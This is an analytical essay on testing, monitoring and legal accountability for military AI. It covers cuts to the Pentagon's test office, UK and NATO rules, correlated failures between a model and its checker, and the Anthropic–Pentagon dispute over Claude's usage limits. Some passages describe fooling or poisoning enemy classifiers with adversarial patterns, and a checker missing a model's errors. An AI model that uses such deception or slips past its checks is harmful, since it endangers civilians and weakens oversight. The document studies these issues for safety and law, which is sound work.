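Congress created an independent office for operational testing in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. Its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. The military services run most of the tests, and the office's staff judge whether the tests are adequate and whether the weapons work in realistic conditions.

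In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the earlier number of authorised posts at 126, but a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the audit on which the article is based, adds up to 89. Staffing had recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

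GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, including some in areas they knew little about. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the Pentagon had stopped work on the contract with the institute that stored it. GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it found no case of this happening.

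Many newer weapons fall outside the office's oversight. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and some of its staff feared that the services would use such routes to avoid legally required testing. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) follows a hypothetical targeting program through the separate route for software. It finds plenty of general guidance on human oversight, but no mandatory planning document or review that requires anyone to show how people will supervise or override the program.

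The public can now see less of the office's work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a summary of the year's testing, is dated March 2026. By 31 July the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two Democratic lawmakers published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The watchdog group POGO (2026) has archived copies of the reports and oversight lists. Outsiders can learn from an unclassified summary whether a weapon was tested realistically, so removing these reports is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

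A different Pentagon office oversees the responsible use of AI. It had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer sets policy and the services and agencies carry it out. With three people, the oversight office can write guidance for hundreds of AI projects but can't check the evidence for each one.

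### What Britain and NATO ask for

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) applies to every defence project that includes AI. It requires developers to state the conditions in which a system should work and to demonstrate its performance with confidence that matches the risk from failure. The directive gives no numbers, so someone must still decide whether a particular detector needs 300 trials or 30,000.

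JSP 936 accepts that people may be unable to explain an individual decision by a learned model and relies on testing to establish the overall risk instead, so the quality of the test data is very important. The directive says teams "must" keep training, test and verification data separate, with the verification data reserved for an independent team, but only that they "should" collect the verification data separately where possible. A team can therefore comply by splitting one collection into three. If that collection has no data from snowy conditions, none of the three sets will, and the tests won't show how the model performs in snow.

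The directive suggests that an AI system may be acceptable if it performs at least as well as the human judgement it replaces. This standard is sensible because people make mistakes too, but applying it requires measuring human performance first. The public evidence on Lavender shows how easily an army can quote a machine's error rate without having one for the analysts it replaced.

Who approves a project depends on the risk that remains after safeguards. The organisation running the project can approve minor and moderate risks itself, while major ones go to a defence-wide committee and severe or critical ones go to a top civil servant or, exceptionally, to ministers. The large organisations within the ministry must also send that civil servant an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. Each of them has appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, according to UK Defence Journal's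 *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Almost all of this checking is internal. The directive recommends independent ethics assurance for large or risky projects but doesn't require it.

The ministry published the directive and a 2025 progress report, but the risk-assessment toolkit, Part 2 of *JSP 936*, is not available to the general public. The directive's cover note describes many requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because the tools needed to meet them were still in development. The directive is therefore better evidence of what the ministry wants than of how its current systems perform.

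NATO has worked on both procedures and field tests. In February 2023, its Data and AI Review Board began writing a certification standard, due by the end of that year (NATO, 2023). NATO also wants the board to produce toolkits that member states may use. The board's published functions describe the certification standard as a process standard. Such a standard can show that a team kept proper records and considered the law, but a team can follow every step and still build a detector that fails in snow.

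The field tests come closer to measuring performance. NATO has six test ranges, and the one in Latvia planned five campaigns in 2026, according to UK Defence Journal's *The NATO innovation badge*. In March, 17 companies tested drones and counter-drone systems there in live conditions. NATO also planned to award "innovation badges" to products that pass its vetting, the first by September, according to the same article. A badge would help a buyer if it stated the number of trials, the weather and the software version. Without those details, a buyer in Norway couldn't tell whether a result from a Latvian summer would hold in Norway.

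### One model behind many decisions

Test results are usually averages, which don't show whether mistakes are spread out or happen all at once. Suppose an army makes 1,000 targeting decisions a month, and 1% of them are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, a typical month has about ten, and a month with more than 20 is very rare. Now suppose all the decisions depend on one model that works perfectly for 49 months and then, after a bad update, gets half of them wrong in the fiftieth. The average is still ten mistakes a month, but all 500 happen in the last month, and a test in any of the first 49 would have found none.

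Human analysts also make mistakes, but usually different ones from each other. If one analyst in 100 wrongly believes that ambulances with roof equipment are launchers, about 1% of cases are at risk of that error. A model that has learned the same rule will apply it in every province on the same day.

Researchers call dependence on one system or a few similar ones a monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that a single disease can destroy. Security researchers warned about monoculture in operating systems in 2003, and others later extended the argument to machine learning models. A monoculture can leave a person under surveillance without a second opinion. Suppose five agencies each use face recognition that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If the programs' mistakes are independent, all five will flag the same innocent person only once in ten billion cases. If the agencies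 all use the same program and the same photograph, all five will flag 1 innocent person in 100, and she can't clear herself by pointing to another agency's result.

Variety also has drawbacks. When five agencies use independent programs, 4.9% of innocent people have trouble with at least one agency, compared with 1% when all five use the same program. A shared program is also easier to test properly, because one set of 3,000 trials covers every user, and one repair fixes it everywhere. If an army buys 20 different detectors and splits the same number of trials among them, testing each on 150 buses, it can't show a failure rate below 2% for any of them.

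The same problem affects software that checks other software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, examines AI models that write, defend and test computer code, and gives a formula for the chance that an error gets past a check:

chance of escape = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for the program are also hard for the checker. Suppose a tenth of an army's pictures are blurred. The targeting program is wrong on 55% of the blurred pictures and 5% of the clear ones, or 10% overall. A checker misses 80% of the errors in blurred pictures and 20% of those in clear ones, which averages 26% across all pictures. If the two failed independently, the checker would miss errors in 2.6% of all pictures. The true figure is 5.3%, because more than half of the program's errors are in blurred pictures, where the checker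 misses most of them.

Ghanem proposes a test of whether a checker's mistakes are independent of the program's. An army inserts errors at random, regardless of how clear the pictures are, then divides the checker's miss rate on the program's own errors by the miss rate on the inserted ones. In the example, these rates are 53% and 26%, so the ratio is about 2. A ratio of 1 would mean that the checker misses the program's errors no more often than the inserted ones.

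Buying the checker from another company may not bring the ratio down. In an experiment that Ghanem cites, Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. He also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether models that build, defend and test the same software all fail together. A different kind of check is more likely to help. A radar image or a simple rule about the age of a record can catch errors that two vision models share, as long as it covers that type of error.

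### After release

When many units depend on one model, anyone who discovers a fault needs to know whom to warn. That requires an inventory that records the model version, task and person in charge for every use. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. An earlier GAO review found that the Pentagon's inventory at the time left out classified activities, which probably include many of the most dangerous uses. A secret inventory would work as well as a public one if the people investigating a fault could read it.

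Releasing an update to a few units first limits the damage from a fault that testing missed. Suppose 20 units together receive 1,000 recommendations a day, and an update makes 1% of them wrong. Staff start investigating at the third error and take five days to trace the problem to the software. If all the units have the update, they will have received about 53 wrong recommendations by then. If only one unit has it, the third error takes about six days to appear, but the total is only five or six. The trial unit must work in conditions like the others', or the fault may appear only after the full release.

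Investigators can use logs to trace an error to its cause. For each recommendation, the army should record the input, the software version, the score and threshold, the time the reviewer opened the file, the decision and what happened afterwards. If investigators find that the detector mistook a water tanker for a launcher because of the tanker's roof rails, they can search the logs for every other vehicle with similar rails. The army should hold these records itself, since a supplier may have reasons not to investigate errors thoroughly.

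JSP 936 requires staff to monitor both a system's performance and whether conditions still match those for which it was approved. Missed launchers are hard to count because analysts normally see only the vehicles the detector flags. If 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged vehicles is a launcher, an analyst would have to check about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one. It is quicker to drive a few dummy launchers past the drones each week, without telling the operators, and count how many the detector finds. This also gives early warning when a dirty lens or a change of season makes the detector less accurate.

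Monitoring is useful only if somebody can act on the results. Under JSP 936, staff must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, and it stays out until the appropriate level has reviewed it. This is hard to do in the middle of a campaign. If 20 people with software are doing work that once took 2,000, they will not be able to keep up without it. Commanders will be less reluctant to act if they can return to the previous version, or turn the system off for just one category or province. Units should also practise working without the system, so that they know how many targets they can handle properly by hand.

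Finally, an army has to find out whom it harmed. If it investigates only strikes that cause a public outcry, it will miss errors in places without journalists or phone signal. A random sample gives a fairer estimate of the error rate, and the 3/n rule applies here too. If investigators examined 300 of the 13,000 targets that American forces hit in Iran in a month and found no wrongly identified buildings, the true error rate could still be 1%, or 130 buildings. To show that there were fewer than 13, they would have to examine nearly 3,000 targets without finding an error. From any errors they did find, they would learn whether to correct the data, the model, the threshold or the review, and which other units had the same problem.

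### Testing under fire

The strongest argument for less testing is that delay can also kill people. In his 2025 Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, Hegseth argued that parts of the test office hampered the rapid deployment of the best systems. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November. Former defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*) that the cuts to the test office could get weapons into service faster, at the risk of losing independent oversight.

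Frequent software updates leave even less time for testing. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) points out that armies buy vehicles and aircraft over decades, while the AI models on board may need updates within hours. An enemy who has found a pattern that hides his launchers will keep using it while the army runs 3,000 trials on an update. At 2,000 buses a week, the test of the hypothetical detector takes 11 days, so an army that updates its software every day can't repeat it for each version.

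However, the army can do much of the testing without interrupting analysts' work. It can run a new version on live video and hide the results from analysts, who keep using the old one. Suppose 20 launchers pass the drones each week, and the new version finds 95% of them instead of 90%. Waiting 11 days then means missing one or two more launchers, which a commander can weigh against the chance of a serious fault. Testers can also run both versions on the archived pictures and check only those where the answers differ. If they differ on 40 of 3,200 buses, one person can check them in an hour. That won't prove a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but it will catch an update that makes the detector start flagging school buses.

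Involving testers earlier would also save time. A GAO review described in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) recommended involving them from the start and testing in repeated short rounds, so that developers find faults while they are still cheap to fix. According to the lawmakers' letter, the Pentagon had acted on none of the review's 13 recommendations by August 2026. The lawmakers also complain that the department had produced no analysis to justify cutting the test office. The memo projected savings of $300 million a year, but nobody has published a measurement of how much sooner weapons now reach the troops.

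These replies don't cover the case where the old version has stopped finding launchers that are firing on a city, because 11 days is then far too long to wait. A commander could approve the new version after a few hours of testing. The approval would apply only to that province and expire in a week, and a second sensor would have to confirm each launcher. The full test would continue in the meantime, and if it wasn't finished when the approval expired, the commander would have to sign for the risk again.

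## Law, contracts and responsibility for errors

A commander can formally accept the risk of using a partly tested detector, but the law of armed conflict determines whether he had the right to take it. The main treaty on the conduct of attacks is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but its central rules bind them as customary law. These rules govern what people must find out and do before an attack, and none sets a permitted error rate. A good test result therefore helps an army's case but can't make an attack lawful by itself.

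### How certain an attacker must be

Under the rule of distinction, an army may aim its attacks only at fighters, at civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions says that in case of doubt, attackers must treat a person as a civilian. Article 52 creates a similar presumption for buildings such as schools and homes. Read literally, Article 50 would let the smallest doubt protect almost everyone who isn't in uniform, so lawyers argue about how much doubt is enough.

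When Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed his information, and that it doesn't override his duty to protect his own troops. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that soldiers may not attack someone when it is unreasonable to believe, on the information they have, that he is a combatant. The ICRC's 2009 guidance accepted that armies can't reach the certainty of a criminal trial, and asked for as much certainty as they can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. Pentagon lawyers long denied that customary law contained any such presumption, but since July 2023 their manual has required commanders to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

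Suppose the evidence gives a 60% chance that a man is a fighter. If the law required only that he was more likely than not to be one, an officer could attack him. Under the ICRC's wording, the officer must first consider what else he could find out. If an hour's work would probably push the figure above 90% or below 20%, 60% isn't the most certainty he can reasonably achieve. The standard's weakness is that it requires the least certainty where information is poorest, which is where people most need the presumption.

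The average accuracy of a list doesn't show whether any particular person on it was listed correctly. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, but not which one, has some doubt about all of them. The British wording leaves open whether that doubt is "substantial".

The ICRC and the United States also disagree about who counts as a fighter in an armed group. The ICRC includes only people whose continuous role is to fight, while the American definition covers anyone who belongs to the group formally or in practice. Suppose a classifier correctly lists 100 members of a group, of whom 70 fight and 30 recruit or raise money. Its precision is 100% by the American definition and 70% by the ICRC's. Lawyers therefore have to choose the definition before anyone labels the training data.

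### Checks that an army could have made

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Many governments interpret "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. A detector's accuracy alone cannot satisfy this duty, because the duty concerns what people do. A planner with an excellent detector must still look at a recent photograph if one is available and time allows. Using a mediocre detector can be lawful if it only suggests places for people to investigate properly.

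How much verification is feasible depends on the time available. The school in Minab was on a list that planners prepared before the war, so there was time to verify it, and the failure to do so is hard to excuse.

Software can make more checks feasible, so a planner who has a program for checking addresses but doesn't use it can't plead lack of time. By the same reasoning, if a well-tested AI detector finds civilians near a bridge more reliably than tired soldiers do, a commander who has one and doesn't use it may be failing to take a feasible precaution.

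Attackers must also call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. This duty still applies when a warning is held in an unconnected database, but the person who has the duty doesn't learn that he should act.

### Software that never fires a shot

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a government that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The government conducts this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result. The United States reviews its weapons under its own rules.

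A classifier inside a missile is plainly part of a weapon, but lawyers disagree about a program that only proposes names or buildings. Some argue that it isn't a weapon because nobody gets hurt until a human decides to attack, and that if it were one, armies would also have to conduct legal reviews of their maps and spreadsheets. Others argue that an army that routinely attacks the people on a program's list has adopted a method of warfare, even though the program can't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* takes a position close to the second, arguing that the Pentagon should treat the software "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

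The broad reading seems better, because reviewers can limit it by asking whether the army would attack different people or places without the program. By that test, Lavender and Maven would need a review, but payroll software wouldn't.

Reviewers also have to decide how many errors are too many. A weapon that can't be aimed at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere. The launcher detector in the first example wrongly flagged 45 of 900 ordinary vehicles, which might be acceptable if an analyst examines every flag. A missile that used the same detector to choose its own targets on a busy road would be very hard to defend. Reviewers therefore need to assess the program together with the people who check it and where the army will use it.

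Armies also need a rule for which classifier updates require legal review. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) treats it as common knowledge that battlefield technology now outpaces armies. A full legal review of every daily update is unrealistic, but an army could require one whenever an update adds a category of target, removes a human check or extends the conditions in which the classifier may be used.

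### Patterns that draw fire onto civilians

Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, imagines an army that makes an enemy's autonomous weapon mistake handbags for rifles near a busy market, so that the weapon fires at shoppers instead of soldiers. The legal puzzle is whether the market was attacked by the enemy, whose weapon killed the shoppers, or by the army that caused the weapon's error.

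The law usually allows armies to deceive an enemy with ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false radio messages. If a printed pattern that fools a classifier is a ruse, the army that deployed the weapon is responsible for the strike, just as it would be if a decoy made its bomb miss. But lawyers who study cyber attacks increasingly define an attack by its violent effects. On that view, putting a harmless-looking pattern on a wall could count as an attack if it caused an enemy's weapon to strike people.

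Whether the deceiver counts as an attacker matters because only an attacker has to weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage. A deceiver who isn't an attacker must still take constant care to spare civilians and protect those under his control from the effects of attacks. Kwik concludes that he may not use a pattern if it will obviously make the enemy's system fire indiscriminately in a crowded street. Deliberately drawing fire onto the market is therefore unlawful on either view, and the dispute is about harm that the deceiver expects but doesn't want.

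The most detailed guidance is the *Oslo Manual*, which a group of legal experts published in 2020 and which binds nobody. Kwik sets out how it allocates an attacker's duties when someone interferes with a weapon without taking it over completely:

| What the deceiver does | Who has the attacker's duties |
|---|---|
| Knowingly directs the weapon at a target of his choice | The deceiver |
| Intends it to strike civilians or to strike indiscriminately | The deceiver |
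| Foresees that it will strike indiscriminately, without intending this | The army that deployed it |
| Contests control of it with that army | Possibly neither |

The third row matters most in practice. A deceiver may want the weapon to make so many mistakes that its owner withdraws it. Kwik compares this with using smoke against guided bombs, which may then land in a field or in a town. Suppose the deceiver expects 100 stray shots before the enemy gives up, 30 of which would hit occupied houses. Under the manual, he does not have an attacker's duties because he didn't want those 30 hits. Kwik proposes that responsibility depend instead on whether the harm was foreseeable.

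His approach protects civilians better, but foreseeability is hard to judge with classifiers. The deceiver usually can't test his pattern on the enemy's model, and attacks transfer unevenly from one model to another. If he tries the pattern on five substitute models, he will learn that it sometimes makes them classify buses as launchers. The rule should therefore cover harm that he would have foreseen after reasonable tests. Otherwise, deceivers could escape responsibility by not testing. Foreseeability is even harder to judge with data poisoning, since the harm may come years after somebody altered the training pictures.

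Painting a red cross on a launcher is unlawful because medics depend on everyone trusting the emblem. A soldier might wear a pattern that means nothing to people but makes a classifier label him as Red Cross staff. He may have wanted any label except "soldier", and he can't see which one he got. Kwik asks whether he has still abused the emblem. Blaming him seems harsh, since he neither chose the label nor knew about it. But an army that tested several patterns and picked the one that produced the medical label would be exploiting trust in the emblem, just as it would by painting a red cross on a launcher.

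A deceiver and the army that deployed the weapon can both be at fault for the same deaths. Even if the deceiver broke the law, the army still has to take precautions, watch for signs of tampering and intervene when the weapon starts to endanger civilians. Kwik notes that commanders may rely on a favourable weapons review, but not after evidence from the field suggests that the weapon is compromised.

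### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve every shot. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include semi-autonomous weapons and some systems that defend bases or ships against incoming missiles while an operator supervises.

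According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing such weapons. Outsiders can't easily find out how strictly the Pentagon applies the policy. A spokesperson would not discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023)). The directive covers weapon systems, so it offers little protection against a bad entry on a target list that officers then approve.

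Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy of January 2026 pushed for fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that he ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied the department would reassess its earlier restraints. On 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. One stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement.

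A yearly review makes sense for technology that changes this quickly. Whether it makes weapons safer depends on which barriers the Pentagon considers unnecessary. The new version was due by 3 September, but by early December no public report had confirmed that the Pentagon had issued it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is building an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, to speed up the use of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The department has also been slow to keep earlier promises. Auditors found nearly half of its plan for responsible AI unfinished, according to *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026).

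### International rules and their gaps

The European Union's AI Act, the most detailed AI law in force, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same face recognition program to police and soldiers, the act applies when police use it to investigate crime but not when a soldier uses it at a checkpoint.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support software. More than 50 states have endorsed its commitments to legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. But the declaration isn't binding, and nobody inspects whether those states comply.

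The UN talks in Geneva failed to open negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. Halfway through the November 2026 conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. A bloc of seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate it within a year, but all 128 parties to the convention had to agree, and the attempt collapsed on the last night. That left only the two-year drafting mandate, which also requires consensus (Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying The Guardian). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Russia blocked formal negotiations, while Jurist blames both Russia and the United States.

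The ICRC has urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Since 2021 it has wanted a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and limits the rest. The United States has generally argued that existing law is adequate if armies apply it properly. Even supporters of new rules have trouble agreeing on what the rules should cover because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, as Just Security points out.

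The United States and China may also have reached an understanding outside these talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after their meeting contained such an agreement. Without a text, neither side can show that the other has broken the agreement.

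### Who answers for a wrong strike

Several people can contribute to one wrong strike, and each controls a different part of the process.

| Who | What they control | Evidence of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Whether staff recheck old entries | Warnings about an entry that nobody investigated |
| Analyst | How carefully they check a recommendation | An approval without opening the file |
| Commander | The staff, the time and the errors they accept | A pace that made checking impossible |
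| Supplier | What the software shows and how they test it | A known fault that they didn't disclose |

Criminal law covers few of these failures. The International Criminal Court, which the United States and Israel have not joined, generally requires intent and knowledge. Suppose a commander approves strikes on 1,000 people from a list he knows to be 90% correct. He can expect about 100 of them to be civilians, but he can say of each target that he believed the person was a fighter and was probably right. This defence weakens as the error rate rises, and it fails if he knew that most of the names were wrong. The Yugoslavia tribunal's standard was broader because it also covered recklessness.

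A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates if he knew or should have known about them. But this doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and perhaps none did if a data clerk forgot to update a file, an analyst trusted it and a pilot followed orders. The commander may still face discipline for running a careless operation. An analyst accused of negligence can fairly blame his superiors if they allowed him only 20 seconds per name.

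Suppliers have strong protection in American courts. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, a military contractor generally isn't liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition matters most for classifiers. A company that knew its detector failed in snow but didn't disclose it would have a much weaker defence than one whose software displayed the army's own false data, which is roughly how Palantir describes its part in the Minab strike. Contracts could make the duty to warn more useful by requiring suppliers to report test failures, not just average accuracy.

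Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has ratified, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, whether or not anyone can identify a guilty individual. It must also pay compensation for violations of the rules of war where the case demands it. Victims' families can rarely enforce this duty, since American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime. As a practical remedy, the army could investigate each credible claim, publish the result and pay compensation without first having to find a culprit.

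### Limits in a supplier's contract

A supplier can also try to restrict how its software is used, and in 2026 a dispute over two such restrictions reached the American courts. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans". On 24 February, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused two days later (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the appeals court's opinion).

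Trump and Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

According to Reuters, Anthropic's reasons were that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Armies have used automatic air defences for decades, so the reliability argument is stronger for a language model that would choose whom to attack than for software that intercepts missiles. The Pentagon argued that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. That is a serious worry about refusals built into a model, though testing could show how often they happen. It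 doesn't apply to restrictions that exist only in a contract, because they don't stop a program from running.

The government's best argument is that officials should decide which lawful uses are allowed, because they answer to voters, at least indirectly, while a company can rewrite its terms whenever it likes. AFPI, an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the government, objects to a supplier having a "private veto over lawful operations". But "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does. For example, American agencies have bought people's phone location data from brokers without a warrant.

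Anthropic's limits were also narrower than the size of the dispute suggests. They did not prevent Claude from helping to pick targets in Iran for officers to approve, and the surveillance limit covered only Americans. A supplier that wanted to prevent another strike like the one at Minab would need a different kind of contract term, such as a requirement that someone check recent images before each planned strike. It would then have to find out whether the army complied, which is difficult on a classified network.

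Courts have split over the government's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, called the measures "illegal and baseless" and found them to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She struck down one of the two supply chain risk designations and blocked the wider bans, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. At the hearing in May, one of the judges in the majority had called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

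Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)). The case was still open in November. Unless the full court reverses the decision, a supplier that insists on limits like these risks being officially labelled a threat to national security as well as losing a customer.
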